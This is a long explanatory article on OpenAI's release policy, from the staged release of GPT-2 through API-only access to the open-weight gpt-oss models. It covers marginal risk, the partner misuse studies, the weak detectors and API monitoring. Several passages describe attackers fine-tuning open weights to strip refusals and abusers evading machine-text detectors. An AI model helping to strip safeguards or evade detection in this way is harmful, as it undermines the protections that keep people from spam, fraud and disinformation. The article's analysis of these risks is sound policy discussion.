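# OpenAI's move from the staged GPT-2 release to the open-weight gpt-oss models

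## What OpenAI released, what it withheld, and what it had said about openness

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It mainly makes large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It published the model in four steps over nine months, an approach it called staged release. From 2020 it sold access to its main language models over the internet but kept the models on its own servers. In August 2025 it resumed publishing language models with two gpt-oss models that anyone can download.

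### Weights, downloads and API access

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts its training text well. The finished weights hold nearly everything that the training achieved, and finding them is the expensive part. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting file is about 61 gibibytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can run or alter the model without asking permission.

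Nobody can undo the publication of weights. A developer can take the file off its own website, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines, whose owners can share them further. In the model card, OpenAI acknowledged that after a release it could neither add safeguards nor "revoke access" if attackers retrained the model to do harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise writes in *AI openness*, a commentary on the gpt-oss release, that a developer effectively loses control over use once the weights are out.

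When a developer offers a model through an application programming interface (API), the customer sends text to the developer's server, the model runs there, and the server returns the answer. The customer never receives the weights. The developer can monitor requests, replace the model or close an account. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. API users also depend on the developer, because they must send it their data and accept whatever it decides to change.

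An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such a model "open-source", but Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) reserves that term for models whose developers also provide the complete source code, training data and methods. With the weights alone, a user can run and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or inspect the text it was trained on. The OECD prefers to treat openness as a spectrum, since a developer can publish or withhold the code, documentation, data and weights separately, and can restrict each by licence.

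Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on chosen data or tasks. A company may fine-tune a model on its own letters so that it drafts in the house style, and an attacker may fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Customers of the API that OpenAI (2020) launched with GPT-3 could already fine-tune on examples they supplied without downloading the model, but the training ran on OpenAI's machines and under its terms. Someone who has the weights can train the model on any data.

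Arguments about whether a model is too dangerous to release use two different measures of risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. A kitchen knife can kill, however many other knives there are in town. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A fifth shop selling kitchen knives in the town adds almost nothing to the danger, because anyone who wanted a knife could already buy one.

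To assess the absolute risk of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it was capable of severe biological, chemical or cyber harm. To assess the marginal risk, it asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models as a group. OpenAI had already used the idea of marginal risk in the 2024 comment, where it cited its own study of GPT-4's usefulness for creating biological threats and reported "no significant marginal risk".

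A known weakness of measuring marginal risk, as the OECD points out, is that assessors who keep comparing each new model with a more permissive baseline can gradually come to tolerate more harm without anyone having decided that they should. When a competitor publishes a capable model, the marginal risk of OpenAI publishing a similar one also falls, although OpenAI's model is exactly as dangerous as before. A change in the market can therefore change a safety assessment, which makes the causes of the 2025 decision harder to separate than they look.

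### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and two larger ones in May and August. It released the full version's code and weights on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI did not announce another downloadable language model for more than five years.

| Date | Model | Form of access |
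|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, smallest version | Download of weights |
| May and August 2019 | GPT-2, two intermediate versions | Download of weights |
| 5 November 2019 | GPT-2, full version | Download of weights |
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 | API, for approved applicants |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | API and ChatGPT |
| 31 March 2025 | Open-weight model, announced only | None yet |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Download of weights |

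Between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, OpenAI still published the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It withheld the weights of the language models its business came to depend on.

OpenAI did not open everything in 2025 either. It kept selling its strongest models through the API and ChatGPT, and *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described it in the headline as keeping its "most valuable IP under wraps". "Reversal" fairly describes what OpenAI did with language models that were useful but weaker than its best, but not the company's policy as a whole.

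### What gpt-oss is

The two models differ mainly in size. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion, while the full GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion. Both gpt-oss models are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts. For each word or part of a word, a small routing component in every layer selects four experts, out of 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. This reduces computation because the larger model uses only about 5.1 billion of its weights at a time and the smaller about 3.6 billion.

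The computer must still hold all the weights in memory, so OpenAI compressed the experts' weights, which make up over 90% of the total, to 4.25 bits each. At 16 bits each, a common format, the larger model would take up about 234 gigabytes and need several graphics processors. Compressed, it runs on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes, which includes many laptops, so OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) recommended it for use on a person's own device.

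Both are text-only reasoning models, meaning OpenAI trained them to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI compared the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, with o4-mini, a compact reasoning model it sold through its API at the time. In its announcement of 5 August, OpenAI claimed "near-parity" on core reasoning tests and wrote that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini on several of them. In the model card, published the same day, it wrote more cautiously that the model approached o4-mini's accuracy. The card's results on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages support the cautious wording. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, against 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3, a stronger OpenAI model. These figures, all measured by OpenAI itself, place gpt-oss-120b close to the company's cheaper commercial models and some way below its best.

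OpenAI issued the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, including for profit, and added a short usage policy. It also published supporting code, including examples of how to run the models. It did not publish the training data. The model card describes that data only in outline, as trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of text focused on science, programming and general knowledge, from which OpenAI had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge. By Reuters' definition, gpt-oss is therefore open-weight and not open-source. Outside researchers can retrain the model, but they cannot read the training data to check how well the filter worked.

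Access to gpt-oss was almost the reverse of access to GPT-4. At launch, OpenAI did not offer the new models through its own API and said only that it might consider doing so. Other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, hosted the models for customers who did not want to run the weights themselves.

### What OpenAI had said before GPT-2

OpenAI's early documents do not fit well with the common account that the company began fully open and became closed because GPT-2 alarmed it.

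In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish their work "as papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The same day, Fortune (2015) quoted the passage on publishing and contrasted this approach with research guided by commercial interests. Many readers came to understand the company's name in the same way. But OpenAI did not require its researchers to publish, promise to release every model, or mention weights in the announcement.

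The founders were already discussing exceptions in private. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the announcement, Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, sent his co-founder Elon Musk a plan for the organisation's bylaws. Under the plan, researchers would need the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made the plainest statement on 2 January 2016. Musk had forwarded a letter from a critic who thought that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and Sutskever replied to the essay that the critic recommended. In his summary, the essay argued that if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one first. Sutskever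 concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange eight years later, in reply to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission, as Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. The company had an obvious interest in showing that he had agreed to less openness, and the quotation in the body of its post stops just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The email is good evidence both that OpenAI's leaders expected it to become less open and that their early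 openness was a way for a small laboratory to attract researchers whom Google and Facebook could pay more.

In its Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI publicly said that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It said it would share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. OpenAI also wrote that it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". By OpenAI's later account, its founders had concluded in early 2017 that their goal would require billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

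By the time GPT-2 existed, OpenAI had been planning for at least two years to publish less, and had said so publicly. The plan rested on reasoning about AI systems that nobody had yet built. No one had misused an OpenAI language model, because OpenAI had not yet built one worth misusing. The evidence that came later favored publishing. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 comment that it had seen no significant misuse of the smaller GPT-2 versions, and that this gave it the confidence to publish the full one. It then withheld the weights of its next model, GPT-3. GPT-3 was much more capable, so the experience with GPT-2 did not settle whether it was safe to publish. Still, the order of events rules out the simple explanation that OpenAI became less open because it had observed harm.

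In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, which suggests that OpenAI relaxed as it learned from experience. He had also seen a competitive reason to release a model. In an email to OpenAI's board of 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduced from court records, Altman proposed releasing a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (Stability AI was a rival that published its models), and expected the release to discourage others and make it harder for new projects to find funding. He does not mention safety evidence in the passage. By 2024, when OpenAI wrote its comment at the request of a US agency, governments had also begun to treat open-weight models as a matter of national policy. This leaves open whether the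 evidence of danger, the market or the politics changed enough between 2019 and 2025 to account for gpt-oss.

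## How the staged release of GPT-2 worked and what it found

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and said it would hold back the full model. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in The Gradient, described a flurry of press stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), did not use that phrase. It called the decision an experiment and said OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Over the next nine months OpenAI released successively larger versions, shared the largest with a few outside researchers and watched for abuse. Meanwhile, students, universities and other companies built similar models.

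### The harms OpenAI named

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue for a page or more, often coherently. OpenAI estimated that about half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, it was a large improvement over earlier systems. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern remembered searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

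OpenAI listed four ways people might abuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, and OpenAI worried that the model would make it cheaper and therefore more common. Its researchers also knew from the start that fine-tuning would give an abuser more control. After fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, they could have it write a review with a chosen star rating and product category, which would be useful to a seller of fake reviews.

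On the first day, OpenAI published the smallest version of the model, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. Its researchers acknowledged that others could reproduce the work, but they hoped to limit who would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. They promised to revisit the decision in six months but gave no schedule for publishing the rest.

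### Four versions and four partners

OpenAI set out staged release as a method only in May 2019, in an update to the announcement. It would publish a family of models from the smallest to the largest and use the time after each publication to see what people did with it. The February version of GPT-2 had 124 million weights, the May version 355 million, the August version 774 million and the November version about 1.5 billion. Researchers also call weights parameters and shorten these sizes to 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B. (OpenAI's early documents give somewhat lower figures for the smaller versions, such as 117M and 345M, because the company later revised its counts.)

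Before publishing the 355M version, OpenAI considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size, how much human help this took and how soon others would publish something similar. It also weighed the abuse it had seen or could infer against the demand for legitimate uses. It concluded that the 355M version carried more risk than the 124M version but substantially less than the 1.5B version. OpenAI did not publish a rule for combining these factors, so each stage depended on its researchers' judgement.

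OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's output with the May release, about 250,000 for each combination of model size and sampling setting. The samples included text from the versions that OpenAI was still withholding, so outsiders could study what the full model wrote, and train software to recognise it, half a year before they could run the model.

OpenAI also shared the withheld models privately. In August it named four research partners that were analysing both the 774M version and the unreleased full version. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model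 was fine-tuned. OpenAI drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing the models and published it for other laboratories to copy. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) is the company's fullest account of the process. It was first published in August and revised in November.

When a developer chooses who gets early access, the testers may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, later took up this weakness in the arrangement and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead. OpenAI's partners did report unwelcome findings about GPT-2, so there is no sign that they held back. But they studied questions that OpenAI alone had decided to support.

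Staged release also depends on preventing leaks of the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022, before publishing its weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service began, which cut short the period the company had planned for study.

### How convincing readers found the text

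The first of the Cornell researchers' two sets of results concerned news articles. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, OpenAI reported in August. A person had generated many samples with the model and chosen which ones to show readers, imitating how a disinformation team might work. The 72% figure therefore reflects the person's selection as well as the model's writing, and gives little indication of how often readers would have found unselected output credible.

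For the second set, the Cornell team asked people to rate text from different versions of GPT-2 and gave each version a credibility score out of 10. The 355M version scored 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the 1.5B version 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase in score from 774M to 1.5B made it "more inclined" to publish the full model.

The argument is about marginal risk, so it depends on the baseline. The full model scored 0.19 points above the 774M version and 0.84 points above the 355M version, and OpenAI called the larger gap significant. The 774M version was the relevant baseline in November only because OpenAI had published it in August. A developer raises its own baseline with each stage of a staged release, so the drift towards tolerating more harm that the OECD warned of can happen within a single company, even without any competitor.

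The scores also measured only how credible readers found a text, not whether it changed their minds or their votes. OpenAI's November summary gave no score for human-written articles on the ten-point scale, so it didn't show whether 6.91 was close to a newspaper's level or well below it. An average also matters less to an attacker than to a researcher, because an attacker can discard the bad articles and publish the good ones.

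A separate experiment supported the view that machine-written text could persuade. For *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model of the same design and size as GPT-2 that specialised in news articles. They had Grover rewrite human-written propaganda and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate 100 articles of each kind. Grover's versions scored an average of 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals. The question asked whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so it mostly tested style. In August OpenAI released the 774M version and said in the same announcement that results like these and Cornell's made it "generally more cautious" about releasing models.

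### Fine-tuning for extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers came closest to testing what a determined abuser could do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the models could generate synthetic propaganda for each. Software for detecting machine-written text did poorly on this output, though OpenAI reported that the software could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a model.

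The study showed that this misuse was possible, but not how much harm it would add, because extremist groups already have people who write propaganda for free. Estimating the added harm would require knowing whether fine-tuned text recruits or persuades as well as human-written text, and whether a shortage of text limits these groups. When OpenAI released the full model, it listed the study under the heading that GPT-2 "can be fine-tuned for misuse" but reported no result on either question.

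### The detector

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, websites could filter it out and publishing the model would be less risky. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model that is good at classifying text, to distinguish the full model's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training collection. The detector recognised about 95% of the model's output.

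When few posts are machine-written, a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 1% of a million posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector were wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990 posts, which moderators might manage to check. OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and it said in November that the detector was not good enough to use alone.

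The test conditions also favoured the detector. Its builders knew which model had written the text and had plenty of examples to train on. An abuser could fine-tune the model or change its sampling method, which determines how each word is chosen. OpenAI had found that fine-tuning made detectors less accurate, and that their accuracy depended heavily on whether they had been trained on text produced with the same sampling method. OpenAI published the detector for researchers to study and conceded that abusers could use it to practise evasion.

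Zellers and colleagues used their work on detection to argue for publishing strong models. The best existing detectors told Grover's articles from real ones with 73% accuracy after training on a moderate number of examples, while a detector made from Grover itself reached 92%. Accuracy fell below 81% when the model that wrote the articles was larger than the Grover model used to detect them. They concluded that if developers keep strong models private, defenders will have little recourse against abusers who build their own.

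OpenAI's detector weakens this argument somewhat. It was built on RoBERTa, which has a different design from GPT-2 and far fewer weights than the full version, yet it detected GPT-2's text well. It needed a large supply of the full model's output, which a developer can publish without publishing the weights, as OpenAI had done in May. The argument holds better for fine-tuned models. To learn what text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 looks like, defenders have to fine-tune one themselves, which requires the weights.

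### What a search for misuse could show

Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions it had already published. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers by skill and resources, from curious people with little technical ability, through those able to build a malicious product, to state-backed groups. They found people discussing misuse in public forums, but most of them showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had died down by May. In November, OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for carrying them out and no actual cases.

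The value of finding no misuse depends on how much misuse the search would have caught. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is abusing a model. If the search would expose an abuser 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would expose an abuser only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 44%. OpenAI did not estimate its own catch rate and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The rate was probably decent for amateurs, who ask for help in public, and poor for intelligence services, which do not. OpenAI also could not count on spotting the generated text itself, since readers found much of it credible and the detectors made too many mistakes.

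A more basic problem was that until November, people outside OpenAI and its partners could only abuse the smaller versions of GPT-2, so the search could only reveal abuse of those. To conclude anything about the full model, OpenAI had to assume that misuse grows gradually with a model's ability, but it might instead start suddenly. For example, a spammer who pays people to write messages has no reason to use a model if its output needs so much editing that the writers are still cheaper. Once editing takes less time than writing from scratch, that spammer and all the others have a reason to switch. Before that point, a search would find nothing, however close the point was. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as output became "more reliable and coherent", which is what a larger model was supposed to offer.

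The intervals between releases were also short. OpenAI published the 1.5B version less than three months after the 774M version, which was the best available guide to the full model. A group planning a campaign might need longer than that to build its tools.

The search for misuse was still worthwhile. If spammers had started using the 124M version within weeks, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stop releasing larger ones. Unlike a full release in February, the staged approach gave it a chance to discover harm from the weaker models before publishing the strongest. OpenAI found nothing, so it could reasonably conclude that the weaker versions had not set off a wave of crude abuse, but it had much less basis for conclusions about skilled attackers or the full model.

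### Objections and defences

Many researchers immediately objected to OpenAI's announcement, and most of them suspected the company of seeking publicity. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote on the day of the announcement that withholding the model "artificially (and unnecessarily)" made it seem more impressive, prevented others from replicating it and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. The next day, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and pointed out that other groups were working on the same kind of model. Packt Hub reproduced both posts.

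OpenAI gained attention, and it ended both its February and November posts with an invitation to apply for jobs. This is weak evidence that it withheld the model for publicity, because a company can benefit from a decision it made for other reasons. Its later work suggests that publicity was not the only reason, since OpenAI spent nine months on partnerships and detection research that few newspapers covered, and published results that made its own detector look inadequate.

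The complaint about reproducible research has better support. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and two colleagues at Brown University, who rebuilt GPT-2 that summer, found that OpenAI's paper gave few details about how the training data had been cleaned. They reported in *OpenGPT-2* that they had tried several times, without success, to reach the OpenAI paper's writers to clarify details of the model and its evaluation. They still rebuilt the model, so Riedl was wrong that OpenAI had made replication impossible, but OpenAI had made it slower and less exact for people who had no wish to misuse anything.

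Other academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had helped develop the underlying methods, described this reaction a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He agreed that the model was mainly a larger version of an earlier one and contained no great new idea, but he thought this criticism missed the point. He argued that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it can be done at all. He had warned about the misuse of language models for some time without much effect until OpenAI demonstrated one.

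Howard also estimated that another organisation could train the full model in a month on 80 rented graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, so OpenAI had probably gained at least a couple of months of "breathing room" by withholding it. He compared this to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw normally gives others time to prepare before publishing the details. But a government that wanted to sway a foreign election could easily pay $100,000, while small organisations that might help to defend against such a campaign could not. Howard did not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

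His point about cost is strong if the main danger is a state, because withholding the weights gave hardly any protection against abusers with plenty of money. It is weaker for the spam, phishing and fake reviews that OpenAI had also named, because the people behind those often have little money or skill, and a price of $50,000 would deter many of them. OpenAI never said publicly which of these threats it was mainly trying to stop.

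Howard's idea of breathing room was one of the two main defences of the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later likewise described the reduced February release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Eric Zelikman went further in his 3 March essay for The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

The other defence, which OpenAI made itself, was that it was practising for later, more dangerous models. In February it wrote that AI researchers would eventually need to decide what to publish, a question long debated in biotechnology and computer security. In November it wrote that it wanted to give others "a test case of a full staged release process". On this view it did not much matter whether GPT-2 was dangerous, which makes the defence hard to refute. But the defence does not fit well with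 the February announcement, in which OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use of the model.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, revisited it in 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Clark cautioned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because the severity of their effects is hard to foresee. He stood by the recommendation that governments monitor AI systems more closely. He was talking mainly about regulation, but the caution applies equally to a company that withholds a model.

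### Replications and rival models

While OpenAI was studying GPT-2, other people were rebuilding it. Zellers and colleagues introduced Grover in May 2019, after spending about $25,000 to train its largest version over two weeks and another $10,000 to gather data. They credited OpenAI's staged release with drawing attention to the danger of machine-written disinformation, and at first gave the largest version only to researchers. In July, Zellers (2019) suggested a more collective process in *Why We Released Grover*, in which the community could examine the code of a smaller model and reviewers would vote on whether to publish the full weights.

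Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had built his own 1.5B version. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had taught himself machine learning, put in about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 of his own money. A Google programme that lends computing power to researchers supplied the rest for free. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Solaiman and colleagues recorded that he decided against it after discussing it with others.

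For a while several groups followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a language software company, decided in May not to release a large model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345M version of its text generator in August, citing the sizes of GPT-2 and Grover already available. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was possible, and noted that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. In the same post, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia, the chip maker, had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights.

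The restraint ended within days, when the Brown University team published OpenGPT-2, a 1.5B model, with its weights later in August. Google had also provided the computing, which Gokaslan and colleagues valued at about $50,000. Two master's students with no previous experience of language modelling had done much of the work by adapting Grover's code. On most of the text collections the team tried, OpenGPT-2 predicted words about as well as OpenAI had reported for GPT-2. The team argued that keeping the weights private protected nobody, since so many others could do the same work, and that publishing them would help people build detectors.

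In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights. *CTRL* (2019) called it the largest language model yet released to the public, and argued that history showed self-imposed moratoriums to be inadequate for technologies with so many uses. Before publishing, Salesforce had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and researchers, review the plan, and it worked through ways the model might be misused. It added a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could say what they were doing with the model.

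| Model | Date | Weights | Documented cost | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | May 2019 | 1.5 billion | $25,000 for training, $10,000 for data | Largest version for researchers at first |
| Leahy's replication | June 2019 | 1.5 billion | €600–800, plus donated computing | Code and smaller models |
| OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 1.5 billion | About $50,000 of computing, donated | Full weights |
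| CTRL | September 2019 | 1.63 billion | Not given | Full weights |

Howard was close in February when he estimated that a replication would probably take at least a couple of months. A public model of GPT-2's size appeared after about six, partly because people such as Leahy who could have published chose to wait. The delay could never have lasted long, and by January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, claimed to have trained a model as good as GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026).

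### Whether the findings or the rivals decided it

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI attributed its decision to publish the full model to the lack of misuse, but in its 2019 statements it gave rivals a larger role in that decision.

In May OpenAI wrote that many groups could already train something like the 355M version and that this had influenced its decision. In August it published the 774M version, although the research results it reported alongside gave reasons for caution, since people believed the text and detectors did not work well enough. The lack of visible misuse and the existence of other groups that could build such models favoured release.

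By November, publishing GPT-2 added little risk, whatever OpenAI's partners found, because OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were public and an abuser who wanted a model of GPT-2's size could download one. If the Middlebury researchers had discovered in October that fine-tuned GPT-2 was alarmingly good at recruiting extremists, OpenAI could have kept the weights private, but the extremists could have fine-tuned OpenGPT-2 instead. Withholding GPT-2 would have had some value if it was better than its imitations, but the Brown team's results suggest that any difference was small.

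Once other large models were public, the Grover researchers made the largest version of their own model available to everyone, reasoning that this could do little further harm.

OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August, but said it released the full model in November to follow its original plan and provide a complete example of staged release. This explanation is plausible because OpenAI had said in August that it expected to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or abuse of the 774M version changed its mind. The rival models may therefore not have caused the November release, but they left OpenAI little to gain by cancelling it. If the full model had been the only one of its kind, the findings would have been too limited to justify publication by themselves.

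The same evidence also does not prove that GPT-2 had been harmless all along. If abuse stayed rare after November, it might have been because the model was too weak to be useful, or because people had had nine months to prepare. OpenAI published GPT-2 everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group to distinguish between these explanations.

### The harm nobody measured

The partners' work mainly addressed misleading news, one of the four harms OpenAI had named in February. None of the four partnerships OpenAI described in August was about phishing or impersonation, although both could be tested experimentally. A researcher could, for example, send harmless test messages to a company's consenting staff, half written by people and half by GPT-2, and compare how many recipients clicked on each kind. A similar trial could have measured how much time the model saved a spammer. Without such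 figures, OpenAI could say that GPT-2's text was credible but not how much more damage a given abuser could do with it.

OpenAI knew least about deliberately altered models. Apart from the extremism study, the work on fine-tuning consisted mostly of the Amazon reviews and the Texas group's research on detection. OpenAI did not report, for example, fine-tuning the full model on successful phishing messages and testing the result. Anyone with the weights could do this, and the unaltered model that Cornell's readers rated was only a starting point for a serious attacker. Before OpenAI next published a language model's weights, in 2025, it fine-tuned the model towards dangerous abilities itself, but it looked for biological and cyber harm, not the disinformation and fraud it had feared in 2019.

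## Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights from 2020 to 2024

OpenAI launched its first commercial product, the GPT-3 API, on 11 June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2. It cited both safety and money as reasons for not releasing the weights. An API served both purposes, so it is hard to tell from that choice which mattered more.

### How an API controls use

In the summer of 2020, a company that wanted to use GPT-3, for example to draft replies to customers' complaints, first had to apply. OpenAI had opened the API only to selected users, in a trial that would be free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI could turn a company down before it used the model.

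If OpenAI gave the company access, the finished tool still had to pass a review before launch. OpenAI said reviewers asked how risky the tool was, who would use it and how the company planned to handle misuse. They worried most about open-ended tools, which let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, because spammers could use them as easily as novelists could. Reviewers considered a tool safer if an employee read each reply before it went out, or if the software limited the length and topic of the text.

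Every request from a customer's tool went to OpenAI's servers under the customer's account, so OpenAI could count the requests, filter them and look for patterns. It could notice an account that produced 50,000 similar product reviews in one night, even if each review looked ordinary to shoppers. OpenAI could then close the account, and it listed harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) as grounds for doing so.

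Selling access also let OpenAI change the model after release. If someone discovered a way to make GPT-3 give dangerous advice, the company could retrain it and update its servers, and every customer would get the new version with their next request. With GPT-2, it could only publish an improved version and hope that people switched.

These controls depend on OpenAI recognising abuse. A request for a moving letter to an elderly donor may come from a charity or from a fraudster. The reviewers examined the company that built a tool, but OpenAI did not know that company's users. Someone whose account OpenAI had closed could try again under another name. The controls did sometimes work against skilled people, including the state-backed hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted, but OpenAI has no count of the abusers it missed.

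The same server inspects each request and meters it for billing. Keeping the weights there prevents attackers from removing the safeguards and rivals from copying the model or selling access to it at a lower price. Rivals can still buy access and study the model's answers, but they learn much less than they would from the weights. A company could have built this API solely to prevent misuse or solely to earn income.

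OpenAI's review of customers is the best evidence in the arrangement for a safety motive. It delayed customers and could turn them away, which a company interested only in quick sales would have avoided. But a scandal over machine-written propaganda would also have hurt sales, so a cautious business might have reviewed its customers for purely commercial reasons.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2020

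In its launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API "instead of open-sourcing the models": money, the size of the models and misuse.

The first reason was money. OpenAI wrote that selling the technology would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI had received under $45 million from Musk as a non-profit and a little over twice that from everyone else. Its founders thought they needed billions a year. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019. In its post about that investment, which TechTalks quoted, OpenAI wrote that building a product "would mean changing our focus" and that it would license some of its technology instead, but it built a product in 2020.

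OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep the weights while selling access. If it had published them, any company with enough hardware could have offered GPT-3 to the same customers. With no training costs to recover, such a company could have charged less than OpenAI and still made a profit.

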